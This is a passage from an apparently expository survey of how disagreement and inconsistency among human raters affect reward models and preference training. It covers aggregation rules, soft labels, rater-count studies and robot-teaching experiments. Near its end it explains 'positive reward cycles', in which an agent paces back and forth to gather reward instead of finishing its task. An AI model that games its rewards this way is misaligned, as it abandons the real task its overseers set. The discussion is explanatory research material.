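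The clearest evidence comes from 44 cases in which the same person scored the same response by the same model to the same prompt more than once, giving scores that differed by 15 to 90 points. One rater scored "Hi there! How can I help you today?" on three occasions, giving it 10, 50 and 100. Ghafouri and colleagues classify 25 of the 44 cases as non-attitudes, meaning the rater had no preference and gave a score because the task required one.

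They classify another 14 cases as constructed preferences, which people form on the spot from whatever strikes them at the time. For example, one rater gave 87 and later 54 to the same neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model. The answer may have seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second. Four other cases look like carelessness, such as a score of 91 for a response that only repeated the user's message. The last case involved a political statement on which the rater may have had a real but unsettled view.

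These proportions exclude repeated ratings that stayed about the same, so the 44 cases don't show how common non-attitudes are. The classification is also partly circular, because the researchers decided in advance that nobody could have a real preference about a greeting.

In a second dataset, PluriHarms, 100 people rated how harmful prompts were on a scale from 0 to 100. Ghafouri and colleagues picked seven pairs of similar prompts and collected 673 cases of one person rating both. In 240 of those cases (36%), the two ratings were at least 15 points apart. But the researchers thought that four of the seven pairs deserved different ratings, for example because one prompt asked for more graphic detail or concerned younger children. By the definitions in the paper's appendix, about 106 of the 240 cases involved those four pairs and differed in the direction the researchers expected.

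The other three pairs are a better test, because the researchers judged the prompts in each pair to be equally harmful. Across these pairs, 71% of the ratings were within 15 points of each other, and 17% were more than 30 points apart. The share more than 30 points apart was 24% for two requests to override a nuclear reactor's safety systems, 22% for two questions about finding security flaws in an app, and only 5% for two harmless questions about executives at Goldman Sachs. One person rated one of the reactor requests 100 and the other 0. Raters may have reacted to technical vocabulary that they didn't fully understand. However, a single researcher decided which prompts were equivalent, and three pairs give little support for a general rate.

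A label can be useful even if the rater sometimes changes their mind. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that a rater who picks A over B 75% of the time has a weak preference, and that training on it can be reasonable. The Bradley-Terry model handles this case well, giving A a score 1.10 higher than B (the log-odds of 75%) whether one person wavers or a quarter of people steadily prefer B. It is a problem, however, when a rater with no preference favours whichever response appears first, because the reward model would learn something about the layout of the screen.

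### Whose ratings a consistency filter removes

Ghafouri and colleagues report that discarding the less consistent raters in PluriHarms reverses the majority verdict on whether a prompt is harmful for 18.6% of prompts. They divided the raters at the median of a measure of inconsistency, repeatedly drew five from each half, and counted a prompt as harmful if most of the five rated it above 50. In the paper's appendix, they report that, compared with a panel drawn from all raters, the more consistent raters reversed the verdict on 17 prompts and the less consistent raters reversed it on 11.

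Some reversals would occur with any half of the raters, since a prompt near the 50-point line can fall on either side depending on which raters are included. A comparison with randomly chosen halves would show how many of the 17 reversals are related to consistency.

A more serious problem is that this part of the analysis measures how much each person's ratings vary within a theme, not whether people repeat their answers. The researchers sorted prompts into themes such as self-harm or privacy. For each rater, they divided the variance of her ratings within a theme by the variance expected for randomly grouped prompts. A ratio near 0 means she rates everything in the theme alike, and a ratio near 1 means her ratings vary about as much within the theme as they would in a random group.

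Suppose one rater scores every prompt about violence between 90 and 100 and every prompt about money between 0 and 10. Her ratio is close to 0. Another rater scores each prompt by how dangerous the request is, and his scores range from 10 to 90 within both themes. His ratio is close to 1, although he may well have read the prompts more carefully than she did. The filter would classify him as inconsistent even if he would give exactly the same scores a month later.

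The filter also tends to remove permissive raters. The more consistent half of raters gave harm ratings 13 points higher on average than the less consistent half, and the correlation between a rater's inconsistency and average rating was −0.65. Ghafouri and colleagues take this as a sign that unstable judgments make the combined ratings too permissive. The same numbers would appear if permissive people distinguished more between mild and severe requests, in which case the filter would remove their point of view as well as noise.

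The researchers looked for a link between inconsistency and raters' age, politics, religion and other traits, and found no strong one. That makes it less likely that the filter excludes a particular demographic group, but people with the same background can differ in how permissive they are. Whether removing or down-weighting inconsistent raters would produce a better reward model remains untested, as the researchers acknowledge.

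### More than one acceptable answer

Raters can also disagree about which response is best while finding several good enough. Chua and colleagues found that a majority of raters approved of two or more responses on 79% of their Malaysian prompts. They call the additional approved responses a hidden consensus and suggest that these responses reflect different cultural, historical or practical outlooks.

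The 79% is weaker evidence than it seems, because the raters were generous, marking responses as acceptable in 625 of 963 judgments (65%). If each rater had accepted responses at random at that rate, a response would have had a 72% chance of getting at least two of three votes, and 80% of prompts would have had two or more such responses, almost exactly the observed share. If all three raters must accept a response, the share of prompts with more than one acceptable response falls to 21%.

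The judges' written reasons are more persuasive. On a question about using Malay in a private company, all three judges accepted a pragmatic answer, and two also accepted one that discussed language and national identity. The judges praised the second answer for explaining the tension between Malay's place in national identity and the way private companies usually communicate. Chua and colleagues chose such examples to illustrate their argument and don't claim they are typical.

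The sample was only 20 people, and the researchers chose prompts on which Malaysians were likely to differ. They took the topics from local forums, social media and podcasts, and had AI models write responses that agreed, disagreed or took a balanced position. A question about converting inches to centimetres would leave less room for several good answers. The researchers call 79% a likely lower bound because they assigned prompts at random, so some regional questions may have gone to people from elsewhere. That claim is hard to accept because the figure is so close to what chance would produce.

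### Separating error, real difference and absent preference

When two raters disagree, one of them may have made an error, they may want different things, or at least one may have no preference. Developers should reduce errors and keep real differences in preference, but if nobody has a preference, it may be best to drop the item.

A single label from each rater can't separate these explanations. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend showing raters some items again, rewording others without changing their meaning, and reversing the order of the responses. Written reasons can help where those tests fail. The results to expect are roughly these:

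| Explanation | Same item again | Same item reworded | Written reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careless error | Label often changes | Label often changes | Missing, or doesn't fit the response |
| Misunderstood instructions | Label stays the same | Label stays the same | Describes the wrong task |
| Real difference | Label stays the same | Label stays the same | Makes sense to a rater who disagrees |
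| Absent preference | Label often changes | Label may follow the wording | Vague, or different each time |

Repeated items also allow a rough estimate of how much disagreement is real. Suppose InstructGPT's raters had agreed with their own earlier labels 82% of the time, which is what a 10% rate of random slips would produce. Two raters with the same preference would then agree on 82% of pairs, and two with opposite preferences would agree on 18%, when exactly one of them slipped. If *q* is the share of pairs on which two raters have the same preference, then

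0.82*q* + 0.18(1 − *q*) = 0.726,

which gives *q* = 0.85. Real differences would affect 15% of pairs, and slips would account for almost half of the disagreement that OpenAI observed. The 82% is invented for the example, and the most widely used preference datasets contain too few repeated items to replace it with a measured value.

To measure how consistent each rater is, Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5–8% of her items, with at least 20 others in between so that she doesn't remember her answer. In their example, this adds only $250 to a $5,000 budget. They recommend at least 15 to 20 repeats per rater, which is enough to catch someone who clicks at random, since she would match her earlier choice on 16 or more of 20 pairs less than 1% of the time. That is too few to rank careful raters, because the margin of error on a measured consistency of 80% is about 18 percentage points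 either way.

Repeating items won't identify a rater who misunderstands the task in the same way every time, because that rater's labels can still be consistent. Oesterling and colleagues found this problem in DICES, a dataset in which 123 people judged the safety of the same 350 conversations. The instructions asked raters to judge the chatbot's response, but some marked a conversation as unsafe because the user had said something harmful.

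Other raters objected when the chatbot changed the subject instead of challenging a harmful remark. The experts who supplied the reference labels considered those responses safe, but the rules didn't specify whether changing the subject was enough. A disagreement like this may start with unclear wording, but someone has to make a value judgment to resolve it.

Asking raters for their reasons may not reliably identify such cases. Oesterling and colleagues warn that people often can't report accurately how they reached a decision, and that AI models' explanations may be just as unreliable. They instead fitted a simple set of rules to each rater's labels, based on the topics and behaviours in the text. To test the method, they told an AI rater to treat weapons as safe and then, separately, to treat drugs as safe, and the method recovered both rules. Its results are less certain for human raters,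 because nobody knows their true rules. Written reasons are probably still useful if developers treat them as clues and compare them with the rater's other labels.

### How many raters each item needs

Three raters can reveal that people disagree about an item, but they give a poor estimate of what share of people hold each view. If 70% of a population prefers A, most members of a randomly chosen panel of three will prefer B 22% of the time, compared with 8% for a panel of eleven.

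Google Research and the Rochester Institute of Technology (RIT) studied how many raters researchers need to compare two AI models reliably. They simulated ratings based on five real datasets about toxicity, offensiveness and chatbot safety, made one model worse than the other by a known amount, and checked how often the ratings showed the difference. According to The Decoder's *AI benchmarks systematically ignore how humans disagree, Google study finds*, the usual three to five raters per item were often too few, and capturing the range of opinion generally took more than ten. About 1,000 ratings in total could be enough if researchers chose a good balance between the number of items and the number of raters per item.

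The best balance between the number of items and the number of raters per item depends on the purpose. Researchers did better with many items and a few raters on each when checking how often a model matches the majority, but they needed fewer items and many more raters on each to measure how well it matches the whole spread of opinion.

Even these numbers may be too low, because the simulation treated every rating as independent. In practice one person rates many items, and a severe rater tends to be severe on all of them. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (Pandita, Welty and colleagues, 2026) reran the analysis with real ratings and tracked who gave them. In a set of social media comments rated in batches of 20, the number of ratings needed to detect the worse model by its accuracy rose from 500 to 2,500 when the simulation kept the batches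 intact. In DICES, one measure of the spread of opinion worked best with 100 raters per conversation instead of 40.

*Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) found that rankings of AI systems were more stable when researchers collected one rating on each of many documents than when they collected two ratings on each of half as many. Despite the apparent conflict, this is compatible with the preceding result, because a ranking depends on average quality, and new documents add more information about the average than second ratings of the same documents do.

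None of these experiments trained a reward model, so "more than ten" isn't a rule for preference data, though the same trade-off probably applies. A developer with a budget of 10,000 labels could collect one for each of 10,000 pairs and learn a good deal about what raters prefer on average, but she would have no direct way to tell which pairs raters disagree on.

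## Training experiments on how disagreement is handled

A developer who collects several labels for each pair can handle conflicts between them by taking a majority vote, training on every label, dropping the contested pairs, or teaching the model to predict the disagreement. Several research groups have compared these options by training models on different versions of the same data.

### Majority votes against all the labels

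In the study that listed ten causes of disagreement, Zhang and colleagues also trained reward models, starting from Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They trained one version on the majority label for each pair and the other on every rater's label as a separate example. They then measured how decisive each model was on new pairs by the probability it assigned to the response it scored higher. A probability of 0.5 means the model scored both responses equally.

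| Test pairs | MultiPref, majority labels | MultiPref, all labels | HelpSteer2, majority labels | HelpSteer2, all labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raters agree on a preference | 0.786 | 0.669 | 0.751 | 0.718 |
| Most raters call it a tie | 0.663 | 0.580 | 0.673 | 0.631 |
| Preferences diverge | 0.798 | 0.663 | 0.722 | 0.678 |
| Significant preferences on both sides | 0.820 | 0.690 | 0.731 | 0.694 |

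On MultiPref, the model trained on majority labels was as confident about pairs that divided the raters as about pairs on which they agreed. Training on all labels made the model less confident, as the theory predicts, because majority votes inflate score gaps. But its confidence fell by nearly the same amount for both kinds of pair. On HelpSteer2, it fell slightly more for pairs that divided the raters.

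The all-labels model's prediction of 0.663 for diverging pairs is sensible, since it corresponds to raters splitting about two to one. Its prediction of 0.669 for agreed pairs is the worse error, because no rater in that group preferred the other response. The model was therefore underconfident about agreed pairs and had not learned to distinguish them from diverging ones.

Length may be part of the reason. If most raters like longer answers, a reward model could assign a large score gap to any pair of answers with very different lengths, including pairs whose raters disagree about length. That would fit the last row of the table, where both MultiPref models were most decisive about the pairs that divided raters most strongly. The study did not test this explanation.

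Some "agreed" pairs are also really contested ones that raters agreed on by chance, since four raters drawn from a population split 70/30 will all pick the same response about 25% of the time. Still, the models gave clearly lower values to ties, which suggests they could learn something about close calls.

Accuracy alone gives no reason to stop training on majority votes. Zhang and colleagues compared the models' choices with every rater's label on MultiPref and found that the majority-label model was right 66.3% of the time and the all-labels model 64.8%. But accuracy depends only on which response gets the higher score, not on how much higher it is. Suppose 70% of raters prefer response A. A model that predicts a 95% chance that a rater prefers A and a model that predicts 70% will both match 70% of raters, but the first has an average loss of 0.93 on those raters' labels and the second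 has a lower loss of 0.61.

### Predicting a mean and a spread

To separate indifference from division, Zhang and colleagues trained a reward model that predicts two numbers for each response, a mean μ and a standard deviation σ. The mean is the response's typical reward, and the standard deviation is how much that reward varies between raters. When a rater compares A with B, the difference between her two rewards follows a normal distribution with

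mean = μ_A − μ_B and variance = σ_A² + σ_B² − 2ρσ_Aσ_B.

The correlation ρ allows for raters who judge similar responses similarly. The researchers set ρ to the share of raters who called the pair a tie, multiplied by a tuned constant between 0 and 1. They used ρ only during training.

The model converts this distribution into labels with fixed cut-offs. A difference between −0.5 and 0.5 counts as a tie, one from 0.5 to 1.5 as a slight preference, and anything larger as a significant preference. Suppose two pairs both have a mean difference of 0, but the standard deviation of the difference is 0.5 for one and 2 for the other. The predicted labels are then:

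| Label | Standard deviation 0.5 | Standard deviation 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A significantly better | 0.1% | 22.7% |
| A slightly better | 15.7% | 17.5% |
| Tie | 68.3% | 19.7% |
| B slightly better | 15.7% | 17.5% |
| B significantly better | 0.1% | 22.7% |

An ordinary reward model would give both pairs a score gap of 0 and a 50% chance each way.

The training loss is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the predicted shares are from the shares of raters who gave each label. If *p* is the observed share for a label and *q* the predicted share, the loss is the sum of *p* log(*p* / *q*) over the five labels. Suppose two of four raters find A significantly better and the other two find B significantly better. The narrow distribution in the table would have a loss of 5.9 and the wide one a loss of 0.8, so training would push the model to predict a wider distribution.

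The researchers tested whether the model could identify pairs with significant preferences on both sides. It ranked a pair as more divisive when the standard deviations were large and the means were close together. They measured performance with AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that the model ranks a randomly chosen divisive pair above a randomly chosen pair on which raters agreed. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

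On MultiPref, the mean-and-variance model raised the AUROC by 0.16, from 0.458 for the ordinary majority-label model to 0.615, with almost no change in accuracy. On HelpSteer2, it raised the AUROC by only 0.10. A model that predicted how likely raters were to give a response each score from 1 to 5 did better there, with an AUROC of 0.648. It flagged responses with a substantial chance of both a 1 and a 5. Its accuracy was 65.9%, compared with 68.4% for the mean-and-variance model.

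Using ties and strength of preference seems to have mattered. Zhang and colleagues also tested the earlier mean-and-variance method of Siththaranjan and colleagues, which treats the rewards of the two responses as independent and learns only from which response each rater preferred. Its AUROC on MultiPref was 0.549 and its accuracy was 53.3%, barely better than guessing.

The 0.16 gain is less impressive than it sounds because the ordinary models scored below 0.5. The researchers had treated a small score gap as the sign of a divisive pair, but in their data a large gap was the better sign. Nemotron, a 70-billion-parameter reward model in the same test, had an AUROC of 0.400, so reversing its ranking would have given 1 − 0.400 = 0.600. That is close to the new model's 0.615, although a developer would need separate data to justify the reversal. The test set contained only 74 pairs with significant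 preferences on both sides, so each figure has a margin of error of roughly 0.08.

An AUROC of 0.615 is too low to justify discarding flagged pairs automatically, but the flags could help a developer decide which pairs to send to more raters. In a similar use, Zhang and colleagues ranked prompts from WildBench, a benchmark of real user prompts, by predicted divisiveness and read the top 50. For 21 of these, some AI models had complied and others had refused, and another 8 were ambiguous requests. They did not read a comparison sample of low-ranked prompts, so these counts don't show how much the ranking helped.

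Using an AI judge instead of human raters is unlikely to solve the problem. In the same study, an AI judge picked a winner on 73.8% of the MultiPref pairs where raters diverged and 73.1% of those where they agreed. On the WildBench prompts that some models had refused, the judge always chose the model that complied.

### Five rules for combining ratings

The reward-model experiments do not show whether the aggregation rule changes the behaviour of the final system. Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested this with 1,095 people in the United States and Germany in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety*. Each person rated five chatbot responses to prompts about gender, using five-point scales for toxicity, helpfulness and three other qualities. The 1,761 responses came from a model without safety training, and each had about three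 raters. On average across the five qualities, raters of the same response gave different scores 85% of the time.

The researchers trained seven language models of 1 to 14 billion parameters with direct preference optimization (DPO), which needs no separate reward model. DPO starts with a copy of the model, called the reference, and compares how likely the model being trained and the reference are to write a response *y* to a prompt *x*:

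*s*(*y*) = log π(*y* | *x*) − log π_ref(*y* | *x*).

Here π is the probability under the model being trained and π_ref is the probability under the reference. Ali and colleagues give the loss for a pair as −log σ(*s*(preferred) − *s*(rejected)). This is the Bradley-Terry loss with *s* in place of the reward model's score. Before training, both values of *s* are 0 and the loss is 0.69. If training doubles the probability of the preferred response and halves that of the rejected one, the loss falls to 0.22.

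The researchers used only the toxicity ratings to compare aggregation rules. GPT-4o-mini scored the trained models' responses for toxicity from 0 to 1. The table gives the average change in this score from the untrained models.

| Rule | Ratings or combined labels | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|---|
| Keep every rating | 5,475 | −0.242 |
| Average, rounded to the nearest point | 1,761 | −0.229 |
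| Majority vote | 1,761 | −0.158 |
| First rater's score only | 1,761 | −0.146 |
| Keep only unanimous responses | about 260 | −0.039 |

Keeping every rating reduced toxicity 53% more than majority voting did. Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement carries a useful signal that voting suppresses. However, they don't describe any attempt to make the training sets equal in size. The figure of 260 is an estimate from the 85% disagreement rate. By that estimate, the unanimous set had about a twentieth as much data as the full set, which may explain its poor result.

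Averaging did much better than majority voting even though both leave one label per response, so dataset size doesn't fully explain the results. The voting method probably accounts for some of the difference. The researchers took the most common of five possible scores and broke ties at random. If three raters give 1, 2 and 5, the vote picks one of those scores at random, while the average is 2.67, which rounds to 3. When only two raters score a response and they disagree, the vote is always a random pick.

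This would explain why majority voting did little better than using the first rater's score. It also means that we can infer less from the 53% about ordinary preference labels. When three raters must choose between A and B, there is always a majority, so voting discards less information than it does with five scores.

The same study found that five-point ratings reduced toxicity 22% more than binary ones (0.242 against 0.198), with a three-point scale in between at 0.225. The researchers made the coarser scales by merging the original scores, and the binary version left out neutral ratings. Merging also creates ties, since responses scored 4 and 5 on the five-point scale get the same binary rating. DPO learns from differences between the ratings of two responses, so some of the finer scale's advantage may come from having more usable pairs. Raters might also behave differently if they were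 given only two options.

Lower toxicity is a narrow measure of success. The experiment doesn't show whether models trained on every rating represent minority opinions better, and a model could lower its toxicity by becoming bland. The benefits also didn't extend consistently to general knowledge. On a test of 1,000 questions, a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model gained 2.5 percentage points after training on every rating and lost 3.6 after training on the majority vote. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model lost 0.5 points after training on every rating and gained 0.7 after training on the majority vote.

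It is also unclear whether the ranking of the five aggregation rules would hold with other training methods, because Ali and colleagues compared the rules only with DPO. When they trained on toxicity and emotional awareness together, DPO lowered toxicity by 0.159, while group relative policy optimization, a form of reinforcement learning with numerical rewards, lowered it by only 0.020.

### Easy and contested comparisons

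*The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Gooding and Mansoor, 2023) describes an older experiment that kept the number of pairs constant. It used OpenAI's dataset of human choices between summaries of Reddit posts, in which some pairs had many raters. Raters split 11 to 11 on a pair about a road trip across the United States and voted 22 to 0 on another about dating a married man.

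The researchers built four training sets of 2,000 pairs each. One had the highest agreement, one the lowest, one a spread of agreement levels like that of the whole dataset, and one a random selection. They trained a 13-billion-parameter reward model on each set and tested it on 1,267 randomly chosen pairs. The set with the spread of agreement levels produced the most accurate reward model, and the low-agreement set produced clearly the least accurate one.

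Gooding and Mansoor argue that people agree most easily when one summary is obviously worse. A model trained only on such pairs can learn to spot bad grammar without learning to judge tone or concision. At the other extreme, a label from a near-even vote, such as 11–11, is little better than a coin toss.

They also compared the reward models' scores with experts' ratings of summaries of news articles. The table shows Kendall rank correlations, where 1 means two rankings match perfectly and 0 means they are unrelated.

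| Training pairs | Coherence | Factual consistency | Fluency | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest agreement | −0.13 | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.09 |
| Highest agreement | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.51 |
| Spread of agreement | 0.54 | 0.35 | 0.64 | 0.74 |
| Random | 0.47 | 0.69 | 0.76 | 0.60 |

The spread did best on coherence and relevance but was far behind high agreement on factual consistency. Random selection had the highest average across the four qualities, 0.63, compared with 0.57 for both the spread and high agreement. The researchers acknowledge that their random set resembled the spread, because the pool of pairs with repeated ratings was small. The safest lesson is that developers shouldn't train only on the pairs raters find easiest. Carefully selecting a mixture may be no better than selecting pairs at random.

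The ranking was similar when Gooding and Mansoor used the reward models to train a small summarization model. They scored its summaries by word and phrase overlap with reference summaries. The reward model trained on the spread led to the highest scores before overfitting set in, and the one trained on low agreement led to the lowest.

### Flipped labels, soft labels and margins

With only one label per pair, a developer can't sort pairs by the raters' votes. Wang and colleagues instead used the average score gap from their ten reward models. They divided the training data into ten equal groups by this gap and trained a new reward model on each group.

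Models trained on the two groups with the lowest gaps did worse than chance on the validation set, and models trained on the next two scored about 50%. The other groups were useful, but the one with the largest gaps was not the best. As in the summarization study, the model seems to have learned superficial patterns from the easiest pairs.

Wang and colleagues then reversed the labels in the two lowest groups, and the models trained on them improved. A pair with a wrong label can still contain a clear difference between a good and a bad response, so correcting the label keeps information that deleting the pair would lose. However, the method could also reverse the honest label of a rater with unusual taste.

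Label smoothing is a gentler method. The developer treats each recorded choice as if a fraction α of raters had chosen the other response. The loss becomes

−(1 − α) log σ(*d*) − α log(1 − σ(*d*)),

where *d* is the score of the recorded winner minus that of the loser. For a single pair, the loss is now lowest at a finite gap, *d* = log((1 − α) / α), which is 2.20 if α is 0.1. These softened labels resemble the vote shares from several raters, except that the developer chooses α instead of measuring the disagreement.

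Margins work in the other direction, by requiring a larger score gap where the preference is strong. In the usual form, the loss for a pair is −log σ(*d* − *m*), where *d* is the score gap and *m* is the margin. If the gap is 2, the loss is 0.13 without a margin and 0.31 with a margin of 1, so training pushes the model harder to widen the gap. Wang and colleagues set the margin from the ten models' average gap and found that this improved the reward model across all the data.

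In *Beyond the Binary*, Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues (2024) based the margin on estimated disagreement among users. They asked Llama-3-70B to choose between each pair of responses ten times. A 10–0 vote gave a margin of 1, an 8–2 vote gave 0.6 and a 5–5 vote gave 0. Evenly split pairs therefore kept the ordinary loss, and the required gap between the two responses' rewards grew with agreement.

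For the test, three people looked at 150 pairs and estimated how many out of ten people would prefer each response. The correlation between their estimates and the reward model's predictions rose from 0.572 to 0.626 on the 106 pairs whose prompts had several right answers, but hardly changed on the 44 with a single right answer. It rose from 0.472 to 0.658 on PRISM and fell from 0.677 to 0.637 on WebGPT, though each dataset had only 25 pairs.

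The ten votes were repeated samples from one AI model, and the targets they were compared with were three people's guesses about everyone else, so neither was a real poll of users. Padmakumar and colleagues present the method as a cheap substitute for collecting several human labels, and they acknowledge that synthetic votes could misrepresent some groups.

### When filtering helps

The experiments seem to conflict on whether to remove noisy or contested data, partly because researchers removed or changed different things.

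| Experiment | Change to the data | Amount of data | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Reversed or softened labels that contradicted ten reward models | Equal | More stable reward models |
| Gooding and Mansoor | Trained only on low-agreement pairs | Equal | Worst reward model |
| Gooding and Mansoor | Trained only on high-agreement pairs | Equal | Less accurate than a spread of agreement |
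| Ali and colleagues | Kept only unanimous ratings | Much less | Smallest reduction in toxicity |

A label that contradicts a strong pattern is often a mistake, and correcting it should help whether or not raters differ in taste. Low agreement doesn't necessarily mean a label is wrong, since careful raters may split 60/40 over tone or length. Removing low-agreement pairs also removes most of the data about difficult choices. A reward model learns very little from training only on pairs that split raters about evenly, but these pairs do less harm when mixed with others.

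Removing pairs that raters disagree on also shrinks the training set. A developer who drops half of her pairs has to compare the result with a model trained on a random half to tell whether the model changed because she removed disagreement or because it saw fewer examples. Wang and colleagues avoided this problem by changing labels without deleting pairs, and Gooding and Mansoor by fixing the number of pairs.

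The choice of test labels can also affect which method appears best. On Wang and colleagues' original validation set, the untreated reward model and the one with only a margin reached the highest accuracy, though their accuracy fell with further training. The researchers attribute this lead to overfitting, since the validation labels contained the same kinds of noise as the training labels. The models with reversed or softened labels performed more consistently across the original set, a version relabeled by GPT-4, and the subset on which both sets of labels agreed.

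Filtering the test set can have the opposite effect. In an invented example, a model trained only on clear pairs matches the majority on 85% of clear test pairs and 50% of contested ones, while a model trained on all pairs matches it on 82% and 58%. The first model scores higher on a test set of clear pairs, but if 40% of the test pairs are contested, the second scores higher, by 72.4% to 71%. A test set drawn from the original HelpSteer2, without its high-disagreement examples, would favour the first model in the same way.

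Wang and colleagues trained policies with their reward models and had GPT-4-turbo compare the answers, so any bias in its judgments would affect the results. On prompts meant to provoke harmful replies, the policy trained with soft labels and a margin beat the one trained without them on 69% of prompts and lost on 7%. On ordinary requests for help, it won 24%, lost 16% and tied on the rest. With only 100 ordinary prompts, a difference of that size could easily be chance. The changes may have helped mainly with harmful requests, where it was probably also easier for GPT-4-turbo to judge which answer was better.

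### Models of individual raters

All these methods train one model for everyone, even when the model predicts how much people will disagree. Another option is to predict each rater's labels separately. Gooding and Mansoor describe a 2022 design by Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues in which one shared network processes the text and learns each rater's labels as a separate task. Developers can still combine the predictions afterwards, but they can see whose opinion a vote would override.

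Training on groups of similar raters is a cruder version of the same idea. Ali and colleagues trained separate models on equal amounts of feedback from women and men, liberals and conservatives, and White and Black raters. The models trained on women's ratings scored 0.035 lower on toxicity than those trained on men's. For emotional awareness, the models trained on liberals' ratings scored 0.049 higher than those trained on conservatives', and the models trained on White raters' feedback scored 0.046 higher than those trained on Black raters'.

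Those effects are small compared with the 0.084 difference between keeping every toxicity rating and taking a majority vote. A demographic label also predicts one person's judgment poorly. Within each group, agreement on toxicity was between 0.33 and 0.44 on Krippendorff's alpha, which, like kappa, is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance. A separate model for each group would therefore still combine many conflicting opinions.

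Models of individual raters avoid that problem, but they need enough labels from each person. Zhang and colleagues point out that several earlier personalised reward models relied on simulated disagreements, where the researchers chose which features people disagreed about and how often. With real raters, neither is known in advance, so the model has to infer each person's taste from a few noisy choices, and it will tend to predict that a new rater shares the majority's preferences.

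A simple calculation shows why dissenting raters are likely to be the hardest to predict. Suppose 80% of raters prefer short answers and 20% prefer long ones, and everyone follows her own taste in 75% of comparisons. A model that knows these proportions sees five labels from each rater and works out which taste is more probable. It needs at least four choices of the long answer before it concludes that someone prefers long answers, because the other taste is so much more common. Its accuracy on each rater's next choice would be:

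| Model | Raters who prefer short answers | Raters who prefer long answers | All raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model for everyone | 75% | 25% | 65% |
| Individual model, 5 labels each | 74% | 57% | 71% |
| Individual model, 20 labels each | 75% | 74% | 75% |

With five labels from each rater, the individual model improves predictions for dissenters far more than for other raters, but its predictions for dissenters are still the least accurate. With 20 labels from each rater, the gap in accuracy almost disappears. Real tastes vary in more than one way, so a real model would probably need more labels. A developer who reports only average accuracy would record a rise from 65% to 71% and could miss that the model was still wrong about dissenters 43% of the time.

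## Experiments with teachers who reward, punish and correct an agent

Long before chatbots, researchers studied human feedback by asking people to train a simulated character or a robot. The teacher watches the agent act, rewards or punishes it, and sees its behaviour change, often within minutes. Most of these experiments are small, but they show teachers' habits that are hard to see in a finished set of labels, such as when they stay silent and how their standards shift as the learner improves.

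### More reward than punishment

In *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*, Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal (2006) asked 18 people to teach Sophie, a simulated robot in a kitchen, to bake a cake. The robot had to put flour and eggs in a bowl, stir them, transfer the batter to a tray and put the tray in the oven. Teachers dragged the mouse up to send a reward of up to +1 or down to send a punishment of up to −1, and they could click on an object to show what the feedback was about. They could not tell the robot what to do. All but one of the teachers succeeded.

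On average, 69.8% of the signals were positive. Most teachers gave more rewards than punishments even in the first quarter of training, well before the robot behaved correctly. The researchers had first suspected that the robot earned more praise as it improved, but this doesn't explain the early imbalance. Some teachers said in interviews that they expected the robot to learn better from positive feedback. Others may have given up on punishment because the robot showed no immediate reaction to it.

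Later experiments give both explanations some support. MacQuarrie (2012) summarises four of them from *Teachable Robots*, a 2008 article by Thomaz and Breazeal. When teachers could also direct a reward at the robot itself, the numbers of positive and negative signals evened out, perhaps because some of the earlier praise was encouragement that teachers had no other way to give. When the robot responded to punishment by undoing its last action, teachers felt less ignored and the robot learned faster.

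Teachers also used rewards to suggest what the robot should do next, although their instructions described the messages as feedback. The clearest evidence is that 15 of the 18 teachers at least once rewarded an empty bowl or tray on the shelf while the robot was facing it. No correct step had put the object there, so the reward could only be a suggestion to use it. The learning algorithm, however, credited every reward to what had just happened. If the robot had just put down the spoon and the teacher rewarded the bowl to suggest picking it up, the robot would learn that putting down the spoon was a good move.

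In a companion paper with the same main title, Thomaz and Breazeal (2006) describe a version of the game that gave teachers a separate way to give guidance, which improved learning on several measures. According to MacQuarrie, the robot needed 39% fewer actions to learn the task. The teachers' hints had been useful in the original version too, but the algorithm had interpreted them incorrectly.

### How generous rewards can create a loop

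A reinforcement-learning agent usually tries to maximise the sum of its future rewards, so generous feedback can teach it to avoid finishing a task. Suppose a robot is three steps from a door, and reaching the door ends the exercise. The teacher gives +1 for each step towards the door and −0.5 for each step back. Walking straight there earns 3 points. Stepping forward and back earns 0.5 points per round trip, so after seven round trips the robot has 3.5 points and is still three steps from the door.

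Most algorithms discount future rewards, multiplying each by a factor γ for every step of delay. Whether the loop pays then depends on γ:

| γ | Walking straight to the door | Pacing forever |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 2.31 | 1.43 |
| 0.90 | 2.71 | 2.89 |
| 0.99 | 2.97 | 25.4 |

The problem is that the punishment is smaller than the reward. If a step back earned −1, pacing would be worth only 0.53 at γ = 0.90, and the robot would go to the door. Thomaz and colleagues set γ to 0.75 in the cake game, which may be one reason their teachers succeeded despite giving so much praise.

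MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, call such loops positive reward cycles and cite W. Bradley Knox's 2012 dissertation among the research that found them. Knox and Peter Stone had earlier developed TAMER, a training method that avoids these loops by using only the immediate reward. TAMER predicts what feedback the teacher would give each available action and picks the action with the highest prediction. In the corridor, it would compare +1 for a step forward with −0.5 for a step back and keep stepping forward.

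The loop is less of a danger in standard chatbot training, where the reward model gives one score to each complete response. Raising every score equally, as a lenient rater might, doesn't change which response scores highest. An agent that earns a separate reward for each step of a long task could still collect more reward by taking unnecessary steps.

### What a teacher's silence means

The corridor teacher reacts to every step, but many teachers don't. *Learning behaviors via human-delivered discrete feedback* (Loftin, Peng and colleagues, 2015) starts from the observation that trainers give feedback in many different ways, whereas existing algorithms were designed as if they all did it alike. Some people reward correct actions and say nothing about mistakes, so their silence suggests that the action was wrong. Others punish mistakes and say nothing about correct actions, so their silence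 suggests that the action was right.

An algorithm can use Bayes' rule to work out what a silence means. Suppose an agent has no idea whether turning left is right or wrong, so it starts at 50%. It turns left and the teacher does nothing. The invented figures below show what the agent should conclude if it knows the teacher's habits, assuming that each silence is independent of the others:

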